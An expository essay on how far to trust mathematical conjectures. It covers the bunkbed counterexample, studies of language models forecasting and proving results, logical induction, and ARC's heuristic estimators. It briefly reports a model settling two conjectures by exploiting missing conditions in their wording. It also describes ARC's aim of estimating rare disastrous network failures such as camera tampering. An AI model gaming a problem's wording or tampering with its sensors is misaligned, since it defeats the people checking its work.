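Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has long argued that his colleagues trust conjectures too easily. In *What if they are all wrong?* (Pak 2020), he observes that people usually defend a conjecture by showing that it holds in special cases and would imply other conjectures, but the support for those other conjectures often consists of special cases too. He also suggests that a conjecture with many interesting consequences may simply be too strong to be true. In a 2025 interview, *Igor Pak : "Beaucoup de conjectures mathématiques sont fausses"* (Laurens 2025), he said that many mathematical conjectures are false.

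Probability theory supports Pak's point about consequences as long as they remain unproved. A conjecture can't be more probable than any statement it implies. If it implies ten independent statements, each with a probability of 90%, its own probability is at most 35%. But proving one of these consequences makes the conjecture more probable, although easy special cases usually add little. Gowers takes this pattern of inference from Pólya.

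Pak's best example is the bunkbed conjecture, which he helped to disprove in 2024. It concerns a graph with an identical copy above it, where vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. A separate coin toss decides whether each edge in the two graphs is removed, but all the posts stay. The conjecture was that a point on the lower level is at least as likely to remain connected to any other point on that level as to the other point's copy above.

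The bunkbed conjecture seems obvious, since reaching the upper level requires an extra step. In Quanta Magazine's *Math’s ‘Bunkbed Conjecture’ Has Been Debunked* (2024), the graph theorist Maria Chudnovsky says that all our intuition suggests it should be true. Pak doubted it because it was supposed to hold for every conceivable graph. He and his colleagues Nikita Gladkov and Aleksandr Zimin checked all graphs with fewer than nine points and found no counterexample. They then trained a neural network to search for larger counterexamples, but found none.

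The idea for a counterexample came from Lawrence Hollom, who had disproved a version of the conjecture for hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join three points. Pak's team replaced each of these edges with a large cluster of ordinary ones. In the resulting graph of 7,222 points, the upper point is more likely to be connected, but only by about 10^−6,500 percent. Detecting this difference by simulation would take around 10^13,000 trials.

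Pak's critics can reply that old conjectures are more trustworthy than new ones because they have survived many attempts to refute them. This argument, which also underlies the example of 100 conjectures above, assumes that people really look for counterexamples. Pak's experience suggests that they have little incentive to. His team gave up its computer search partly because a counterexample found that way would have been only about 99.99% certain. Journals would probably not have accepted it as a proof, and his two younger colleagues would soon need jobs.

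Another reply is that a false conjecture may still be nearly right. Mathematicians still believe the statement about connections inside solids that motivated the bunkbed conjecture. Haag and colleagues kept most of the local-global conjecture by listing its exceptions. In both cases, people had generalised too far from a claim that may well be true.

Pak's argument is also less convincing for conjectures with a well-tested random model. Goldbach's conjecture and the bunkbed conjecture both cover infinitely many cases, but under the random model of the primes, exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture become less likely as the numbers grow. Nobody had a comparable reason to think that larger graphs were less likely to violate the bunkbed inequality.

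AI systems may reduce the bias towards proving conjectures, because they can try to both prove and refute a statement at little cost. Jenne and colleagues told their models not to assume that a statement was true just because somebody had called it a conjecture, and a typical attempt cost less than two dollars. If a conjecture survives a prompt like that, the models have at least deliberately tried to refute it.

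## How well language models forecast mathematical results

A language model can forecast whether a statement is true, whether the model itself will prove or refute it, or whether a calculation will give a certain value. Reasonable probabilities for these can differ widely, even for one problem. A well-informed forecaster might put the probability that Goldbach's conjecture is true above 99% and the chance of settling it this week near zero. The same forecaster might give 50% to the claim that the number of ways to write 10³⁰ as a sum of two primes, ignoring order, is even. A good record on one kind of forecast is therefore little evidence of skill at the others.

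### Whether the model will succeed

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's forecasts of its own success. In August 2026 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces using differential equations. Half were to be little known and half better known, and the list was to include only conjectures the model thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, with either a proof or a counterexample counting as success. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search and computing tools, while other copies acted as reviewers.

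Thirteen of the conjectures were unsuitable. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. The model answered the other two only by exploiting a missing condition. In one, the wording let a parameter equal 0, which made the equation hold automatically.

For the remaining 87, the mean stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes. There were 9, or 10.3%. (Other people solved three more after the forecasts, but these count as failures here.) The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have given. All nine solutions have Lean certificates, though some assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

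| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, but it solved more of the problems it was more confident about. Khaitan and colleagues measure this with a statistic called AUROC. Among all pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, it is the share in which the solved one had the higher forecast, counting ties as half. For example, the model ranked one pair correctly when it gave 85% to a conjecture in hyperbolic geometry that it solved and 50% to the hot spots conjecture for convex regions of the plane, which it did not solve. It ranked another pair incorrectly, since it solved a conjecture it had given 50% and failed on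 the one it had given 90%.

Across all 702 pairs, the AUROC was 0.714, where random forecasts would average 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster can rank problems fairly well and still give very inaccurate probabilities. Dividing every forecast by ten, for example, would not change the AUROC.

Ranking conjectures by the model's forecasts could help someone decide which to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. But five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, so the ranking's apparent success could be luck. They also do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked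 harder where it was more confident, its forecasts would look better than they were. In a different sample, Jenne and colleagues found that advance scores for how solvable conjectures looked were only weakly related to the outcomes.

### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

Khaitan and colleagues say the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from a simpler claim. One conjecture was that a certain minimal surface, the mathematical version of a soap film, can be deformed in exactly four independent ways that reduce its area. The model forecast an 85% chance that it would settle this. It showed that the answer depends on the signs of two explicit quantities, but could not prove what the signs were. It also reduced the conjecture with the 90% forecast to a family of inequalities that nobody had proved.

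A reduction can seem to complete most of a proof even when the remaining claim is as hard as the original. This explanation is plausible, but Khaitan and colleagues support it with examples and do not count how many of the 78 failures it explains.

The way the model chose its problems may also have inflated its forecasts. It had to find 100 conjectures with a forecast of at least 50%, and almost half of the 87 ended up between 50% and 59%. If its estimates were noisy, keeping only the high ones would favour problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its forecasts might be less inflated for problems someone else picked. The study covers one model and one field, and has no forecasts below 50%.

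Models can also be too pessimistic. Claude, for example, expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take longer than it did. But that forecast was about whether anyone would produce a proof, not whether the hypothesis was true, and a single case cannot show a tendency.

### Whether a statement is true

Nobody seems to have published a good test of the probabilities that language models assign to open conjectures. Such a test would record a model's probabilities for many conjectures and score them once the conjectures were proved or disproved. The study in geometric analysis is not such a test, because a 70% chance of settling a conjecture does not show whether the model rates a proof or a counterexample as more likely.

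Researchers have tested models on statements whose truth they already knew. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a collaboration, started by Terence Tao, that worked out which simple algebraic laws imply which others. For example, if x = x∗y for all x and y, then x = x∗x, because y can equal x. A small neural network, not a language model, was trained on some of these implications and predicted whether others were true, with 99.7% accuracy on 22 million implications. It had learned from many very similar questions, which are rarely available to someone judging a new conjecture.

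SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* tested language models on the same kind of question. The first stage required only a yes-or-no answer, and the second also required a machine-checkable proof or counterexample. A yes-or-no answer does not give a probability, and its accuracy depends on the mix of true and false implications. *Less Is More* (2026) lists one set with 195 true and 205 false implications and another with 24 true and 45 false. Always answering "false" would be right 51% of the time on the larger set and 65% on the smaller one.

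*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes another indirect test, in which models are asked to prove false statements, some of them altered versions of true ones. A model gets two points for explicitly pointing out that the statement is false and none for treating it as true. A score of zero can reveal a model that accepts whatever it is asked to prove, but it might also come from a model that judges the statement likely to be false and still follows the instruction to prove it.

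The best evidence that a model can recognise a truth it cannot prove comes from tests on computer programs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 2,328 C programs stops for every input, a question no algorithm can answer for all programs. The models had to judge from the code alone. When they answered no, they also had to describe a path on which the program runs forever, in a form that a separate tool could check.

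GPT-5, a model from 2025, had F1 scores of 0.98 on programs that always stop and 0.97 on programs that can run forever. (An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) However, only 41% of its correct "runs forever" answers came with a valid path as proof, and none of the failures was a formatting error. The model was far better at recognizing that a program could run forever than at proving it, so its success rate at proofs would be a poor guide to how far to trust its verdicts.

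Sultan and colleagues also used agreement between answers as a rough measure of confidence. They drew ten answers from the model for each program and replaced them with "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. The competition that supplied the programs gives 2 points for a correct "stops" and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so the answer is worth giving only if it is more than 94% likely to be right. Replacing conflicting answers with "unknown" raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5's answers disagreed on only 3% of programs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but these results don't establish that seven matching answers out of ten mean a 70% chance of being right.

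### What a calculation will give

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement between a model's answers works as a probability that the most common answer is correct. They asked each model each question 50 times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Their questions included school word problems and competition mathematics, and they ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

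Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they had to answer at once. On questions where the most common answer made up about 30% of a model's responses, that answer was right about 30% of the time. The model had no room to work out the answer, so this percentage is a credence about an unfinished calculation. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, though less often right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the probabilities language models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions were often calibrated.

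Nakkiran and colleagues use the training of base models to explain why their confidence tends to match their accuracy. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60%. Lowering the probability of its top answer on those questions would help it predict its training text better, so training should remove the overconfidence. This correction works only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

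That condition fails when the model reasons step by step, because the model cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. For instance, if 30 of the 50 attempts at every question reach the correct answer and the other 20 scatter among different wrong answers, the confidence is 60% but the most common answer is always right. Further training with rewards also worsened calibration, usually by making models overconfident. The models that now solve research problems reason at length and have had much of this training, so we should not expect them to retain the good calibration of base models.

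Other studies test whether models can predict a program's output without running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, each given inputs that led to shorter and longer runs. The best of seven model settings predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of the shorter runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. Its accuracy in predicting the program's state was 65.5% at checkpoints inside a loop and 63.5% at checkpoints after it. These figures measure only accuracy, not whether the model's confidence also fell on the longer runs.

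*MLE-World* (2026) presents a model trained to predict the results of machine-learning programs. It predicted the printed output correctly for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general model given only instructions. Training on past runs evidently helps a lot. But the results of such programs can depend on information that is not in the code, so some of the remaining errors are not calculation errors.

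### Scoring probabilities against exact answers

In most of these tests, each question has only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell whether 60% or 80% was the better forecast. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using small invented worlds where the right probability can be calculated for every case. The models read short memos about whether a journal will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, or whether an AI worker has leaked a secret.

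The leak example shows how the calculation works. The secret is one letter of the alphabet. An AI worker writes a 16-letter code in a file name, and with probability 1/2 it hides the secret letter at a fixed position. Otherwise all 16 letters are random. The memo reveals only that the secret is between a and h, and the letter at the key position is h. If the worker leaked the secret, a letter between a and h was certain to appear there. If not, the chance was 8/26. By Bayes's formula, the probability of a leak is

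1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34 = 0.765.

The models do not know the rule or the key position, and have to infer them from other memos with known outcomes. Dai and colleagues score a stated probability q against the exact probability p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over all cases:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The score is zero when the answer q equals p and grows quickly for overconfident answers. With p = 0.765, an answer of 50% scores 0.15 and one of 99% scores 0.55.

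Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, giving each 25 example memos. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average score on journal decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best in the other two worlds. More examples did not always help. On journal decisions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, worsened from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. The score of Jev, a model designed to return probabilities, improved from 0.248 to 0.203 with the same examples. Both models improved on company defaults when given examples.

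*ProbabilityBench* tests uncertainty that comes from missing facts about the case, not logical uncertainty, so someone with unlimited computing time would still have to answer 76.5%. If the question were a mathematical calculation, that person could work out the result and give it a probability of 0 or 1. A similar test of logical uncertainty could use questions like Gowers's, where about 7% of equally arbitrary procedures lead to a prime, and check whether a model without tools answers 7%. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a useful scale.

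### Would rescaling the forecasts help?

If a model is consistently overconfident, its past results can be used to adjust its forecasts. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that three standard methods can partly correct miscalibration without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of every forecast's odds by the same number. Platt scaling also adds a constant, and isotonic regression converts the original forecasts to adjusted ones using any curve that never goes down.

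The forecasts in geometric analysis show why the choice of rescaling method matters. Temperature scaling can pull a forecast of 62% towards 50% but never below it, so it could not have lowered that forecast to the actual success rate of 10%. Multiplying every forecast by about one sixth would have improved the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.090, but a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored 0.093. Almost all the improvement therefore comes from knowing the overall success rate, which is available only because the problems have already been tried. Rescaling also leaves the ranking of the problems unchanged, so it cannot help predict which ones the model will solve.

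A correction can fail badly when the problems change, as the two halves of the same list show. The results for the 92 conjectures still open when the model made its forecasts were as follows.

| | Lesser-known | Better-known |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 46 | 46 |
| Mean forecast | 65% | 58% |
| Solved | 8 | 1 |
| Successes predicted by a correction fitted to the other half | 1.1 | 7.1 |

A correction fitted to the lesser-known problems would have predicted about seven times too many successes on the better-known ones. A correction fitted to the better-known problems would have predicted about one success on the lesser-known ones, where there were eight. If the two halves were equally hard and the problems independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. Because some of the problems are related, chance could produce such a split somewhat more often than that,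 but lesser-known conjectures are probably easier on average.

The difference between fields can be larger still. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, most of which had probably received little attention. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the model in the geometric analysis study, settled 43% of a random sample of 100 with a budget of $200 per conjecture. Dividing its forecasts by six would cap them at 17%, well below that success rate. Each tenfold increase in budget added roughly ten percentage points to the success rate, so a forecast that does not state the budget is hard to correct.

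Applying the same correction to every forecast can make some of them worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Lowering every 70% forecast would then help on hard questions but hurt on easy ones. A correction would also need refitting for each new model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues compared 15 leading models by Brier score and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

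A safer approach is to try a random sample of the new problems first and use its success rate to predict the rest. The sample needs to be larger than one might expect. Three successes in 30 attempts give an estimated rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 26%.

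## Methods for giving probabilities to unfinished computations

The language models in these tests learned from examples how to give probabilities. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have instead asked what rules such probabilities should follow. They call the subject logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what we know but that we have not worked out.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) contrast uncertainty about the result of a computation with uncertainty about facts one has not observed. We can work out by reasoning alone what a program will print if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but if its output depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin.

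### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

Ordinary probability theory allows a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the coin but not for the digit. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic every statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. The probability of a 7 must then be at least that of 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning gives a probability of 0. A credence of 0.1 breaks the requirement either way, and so does Gowers's 7% for his arbitrary seven-digit number.

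The usual defence of these laws is an argument about betting. Bruno de Finetti showed that someone whose credences break the laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can also guarantee that someone loses just by knowing a mathematical fact that the other person does not. Anyone who offers fair-looking odds on a digit of π will lose to a bookmaker who has computed it, but that does not make the offer irrational.

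The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950 and proposed weaker laws for reasoners with limited time. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described the credences that someone with unlimited time should reach: 1 for every theorem, 0 for every contradiction, and consistent values for statements the axioms leave open. He also required that someone who verifies the cases of a universal claim one after another, skipping none, should approach certainty that the claim is true. No computable method can meet both requirements. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested applying the law about implications only to implications that somebody has proved. This removes the contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it leaves open what credence to hold before a proof is found.

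### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues chose to weaken the betting argument. They treat credences as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Their model has three parts:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
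- A market sets a price for every statement each day.
- Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. An efficient trader works out its strategy for day n in at most a fixed power of n steps.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which statements are true, so the trader has a possible net worth for each assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these possible net worths never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

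For example, suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day can lose at most what it spends before the theorem appears on the list. After that, it is certain to make 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Prices that respond to trades can lead to paradoxes. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Every trader should then buy it at 40 cents but sell it at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 cents must then do neither at some price in between.

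With this restriction, they can construct a logical inductor as follows.

1. List all efficient traders, and on day n use the first n of them.
2. Limit each trader's possible losses, and scale down its trades so that all the traders together can lose only a bounded amount.
3. Combine them into one large trader.
4. Search for prices at which the large trader's orders for that day would earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

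The large trader's total earnings then stay below $1. Because it includes a scaled-down copy of every efficient trader, it could exploit the market if any of them could, so none of them can.

Logical inductors also give sensible probabilities to statements that look random. Suppose an infinite list contains statements that are easy to write down, such as "this digit of π is a 7" for later and later digits. Suppose also that a fraction p of them are true, and that the fraction is still p in every infinite selection an efficient rule can make, even if the rule uses the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th statement on day n then approaches p. If the price kept returning to 15 cents when only a tenth of the statements were true, a trader could sell a share each time. The trader would pay out $1 one time in ten and earn an average of 5 cents per share, and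 could limit risk by keeping few bets open at once.

Their example uses positions in π that grow so fast that the fourth is too long to write out. Using the n-th digit would not work, because a trader has enough time on day n to compute it. If a tenth of the chosen digits are 7s and no efficient rule predicts them better than that frequency does, the credence in a 7 settles near 0.1 for digits the inductor has not had time to compute. Both conditions are assumptions about π that, like its normality, nobody has proved.

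Another theorem covers facts that are easy to list but hard to prove. For example, a very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does, and the only way to prove it for a particular input n is to run the program. A logical inductor still learns the pattern. For large n, its credence that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n is close to 1 by day n, however long the run would take. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, explains that, in general, if prices did not reflect a pattern that an efficient program can find, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market.

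These guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone set all of its prices to zero on the 23rd day, or on any finite number of days, so the theory does not constrain anyone's credences this year. No general method can calculate how long to wait. If one could compute a date by which each theorem's price must be close to $1, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible. The construction is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

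Even good credences can look badly calibrated for a long time. Suppose a list of statements is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and for each block an unpredictable digit of π determines whether its statements are all true or all false. A credence of 50% is right for every statement. But each new block makes up about 90% of the list so far, so at the end of a block the share of true statements is either at least 90% or at most 10%. The groups of related conjectures in the geometric analysis study caused a milder form of this problem.

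### Heuristic estimators

A logical inductor that came across the calculation predicting infinitely many twin primes would raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture only after learning from experience that such calculations predict well. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) make this point in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, where they propose a method that responds to the argument itself. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety.

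"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" compares its proposed heuristic estimator with a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof. The estimator takes a quantity and a list of arguments and always returns a best guess, which further arguments can change. It presumes that quantities are independent unless an argument shows otherwise.

The variance of a sum is a small example:

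Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much X and Y vary together, and it is zero if they are independent. Suppose X and Y each have variance 2. Without any argument about how they are related, the estimator takes the covariance to be zero and estimates the variance of X + Y as 2 + 2 = 4. Then someone points out that X = a + b and Y = b + c, where a, b and c are independent and each have variance 1. Because X and Y share the term b, their covariance is 1. The estimator adds twice the covariance, which raises the estimate to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. This is correct, because X + Y = a + 2b + c, which has variance 1 + 4 + 1.

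Medical tests raise the same issue. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a thesis on forming beliefs with limited information and computing power, gives an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of people and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive result raises it to about 9% if the tests are independent, but leaves it at about 1% if the second test always repeats the first one's errors.

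Christiano and colleagues list six conditions that a good estimator should satisfy:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up. For example, the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y.
3. The estimator respects proofs. If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some argument must keep the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
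4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator that satisfied all six conditions. One that they tried tracks the covariances established by arguments and sets the rest to zero, which violates the third condition. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and arguments have shown that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. No argument has addressed the covariance of X and Z, so the estimator sets it to zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative.

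A natural repair in this case is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate 0.42. But similar failures occur with relations that involve many variables, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient repair for those. ARC has also tried to formalise the principle that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. *Research update* explains why the group rejected one version, called accuracy, after running into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments.

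An estimator's output differs from a credence because it leaves out the chance that someone will later find a relation nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the equation a³ + b³ = c³. In a random model, the equation has infinitely many solutions with probability 1, but the expected number is only about one for a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, an outcome with a probability of about 5% in the model. However, a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

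### Cherry-picked arguments

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can mislead if someone has selected it for that purpose. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, of which 40 are +1 and 60 are −1, so the true total is −20. Each argument consists of working out one term, and terms not yet worked out count as 0, so the estimate starts at 0. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can raise the estimate to +40, and each correct argument they give moves it further from the true total.

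A debate between two sides does not solve the problem. In a finite version of an example from Christiano and colleagues, 30 terms equal 2 and 60 equal −1, so the total is 0. The two sides take turns, one revealing only positive terms and the other only negative terms. After 30 turns each, the estimate is 60 − 30 = 30, because each positive term is twice the size of a negative one.

Proving upper and lower limits for a quantity does not always make its estimate settle. Christiano and colleagues describe a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but whose estimate selected arguments can keep moving from nearly −1 to nearly 1 and back forever. Correcting for this would require information about how the arguments were chosen, which the estimator's definition does not include.

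The open problem is to find an estimator whose estimates respond to sound heuristic arguments but not to misleading ones. For example, once it has the standard argument for the number of twin primes, its estimate should stay close to that prediction whatever arguments an opponent adds. An estimator could pass any fixed set of such tests by storing the answers, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large set of tests private. They hope cherry-picked arguments are a serious problem only for badly behaved quantities, and say the whole project would be in doubt if ordinary ones were affected too.

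### Coincidences in computations

In a counterpart to Gowers's no-miracle principle, Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no true statement is permanently implausible to a good estimator. If some arguments push the estimate for a true statement towards zero, another argument should be able to raise it again. They summarise this as "everything happens for a reason". The conjecture is a strong condition for claims about all whole numbers. A random model gives such a claim probability 0 unless the chance of an exception falls quickly enough as the numbers grow, so every true claim of this kind would need an argument that exceptions among large numbers are very unlikely.

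As evidence, they say mathematicians have found heuristic explanations for most well-studied numerical patterns, including many they cannot prove. For example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that, up to a given limit, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. The best candidate they know of for an exception is the consistency of strong axiom systems, such as the usual axioms of set theory.

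For a finite computation, the principle has to limit the length of the argument, because one can always check every case. If a circuit with m input bits outputs 1 for every input, checking all 2^m inputs proves this but does not explain why it is true. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding the argument's length to the surprise that remains after it, measured as minus the logarithm of the estimate. For every true statement, some argument should keep this total below the statement's length plus a constant, with an allowance for the length of any opposing arguments.

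In 2025 ARC proposed a more precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a unique string of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and for a random circuit, about 2ⁿ of them should have outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be an enormous coincidence if none did. The conjecture states that whenever none do, there is a reasonably short argument that an efficient checker accepts, while for 99% of random circuits the checker accepts no argument. The argument does not have to be a proof, so the checker may make some mistakes.

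### Estimating what neural networks do

ARC wants to use heuristic estimators on neural networks. Developers learn how a network behaves mainly by running it on examples, which may never include a rare but disastrous failure. An estimator that works from the network's weights, the numbers set by training, might give the probability of such a failure without producing one. It might also show why a network gives a certain answer. For example, a network might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts a smiling person in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

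In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating network outputs better than random sampling does, as Eric Neyman explains in *ARC progress update* (2025). ARC's Jacob Hilton describes the conjecture behind this goal, called the matching sampling principle, in his talk *Low probability estimation*. According to this principle, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the system's structure can estimate it at least as well.

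ARC reached this goal for one simple type of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Each layer of an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes the results to the next layer. In the version ARC mainly tested, negative sums are first replaced with zero. The task is to estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights when its inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve.

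The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. ARC's method, called cumulant propagation, estimates how the values in each layer are distributed without running the network on any input. The first layer is easy, because a weighted sum of independent bell-curve inputs also follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is s, replacing negative values with zero gives an average of 0.399s. In later layers, the values are related to each other and no longer follow bell curves exactly. The method tracks the simplest of these relations and departures from the bell curve, and treats the rest as zero.

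The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for layers of n units and a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². This holds for networks of a fixed depth when the required error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

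The advantage was even greater for rare events. With N samples, random sampling is almost useless for events much rarer than 1 in N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with less than 30% error.

The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised them for real hardware, and they work less well on deeper networks. A bigger limitation is that they work only for networks with random weights, where presuming independence is relatively safe. Training can create complex relations between the values inside a network, and these relations may matter most for its behaviour.

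Alignment Research Center staff hope to handle trained networks by giving the algorithm advice about which relations to track and updating that advice after each training step. They compare the results for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expect the inductive step to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls its wider plan to explain the behaviour of neural networks "an ambitious bet".

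### Testing the methods on two refuted conjectures

The Mertens conjecture and the local-global conjecture for circle packings are both false, so they make good test cases for these methods. Nobody has a practical logical inductor or a satisfactory heuristic estimator to run on them, but the definitions and theorems show roughly what each method would have done.

A heuristic estimator given Denjoy's coin-toss argument in 1931 would have assigned probability 0 to Mertens's claim that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x. It would have been right 54 years before the disproof, but partly for the wrong reason, because the coin model overestimates the size of M(x). The formula for M(x) as a sum of waves would have corrected the model, as noticing the covariance corrected the variance of the sum, but the probability would have stayed at 0 because waves with independent phases eventually line up.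 Only an argument for linear relations among the zeta zeros could have raised the probability, and no such argument was known.

A logical inductor could have given good probabilities to individual cases of the conjecture. Suppose that on day n it prices the statement that M(x) is within the limits at x = 2ⁿ. A trader could approximate M(x) by adding up the waves from the lowest zeros, which is much faster than computing M(x) itself. To avoid being exploited, the inductor would eventually have to take this method into account. Its prices would then be close to 1 for most n, but lower when the waves nearly line up in one direction.

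The theory constrains the probability of the conjecture as a whole much less. That probability must tend to 0, because a long enough computation would refute the conjecture, but the theory sets no limit on how long this takes. A logical inductor could have given the conjecture a probability of 99% in 1984 without breaking any rule. Ingham's theorem of 1942 means that the conjecture should be no more probable than the linear relations it implies. Logical inductors are certain to respect that only in the limit, so the theorem would not have ruled out the 99%.

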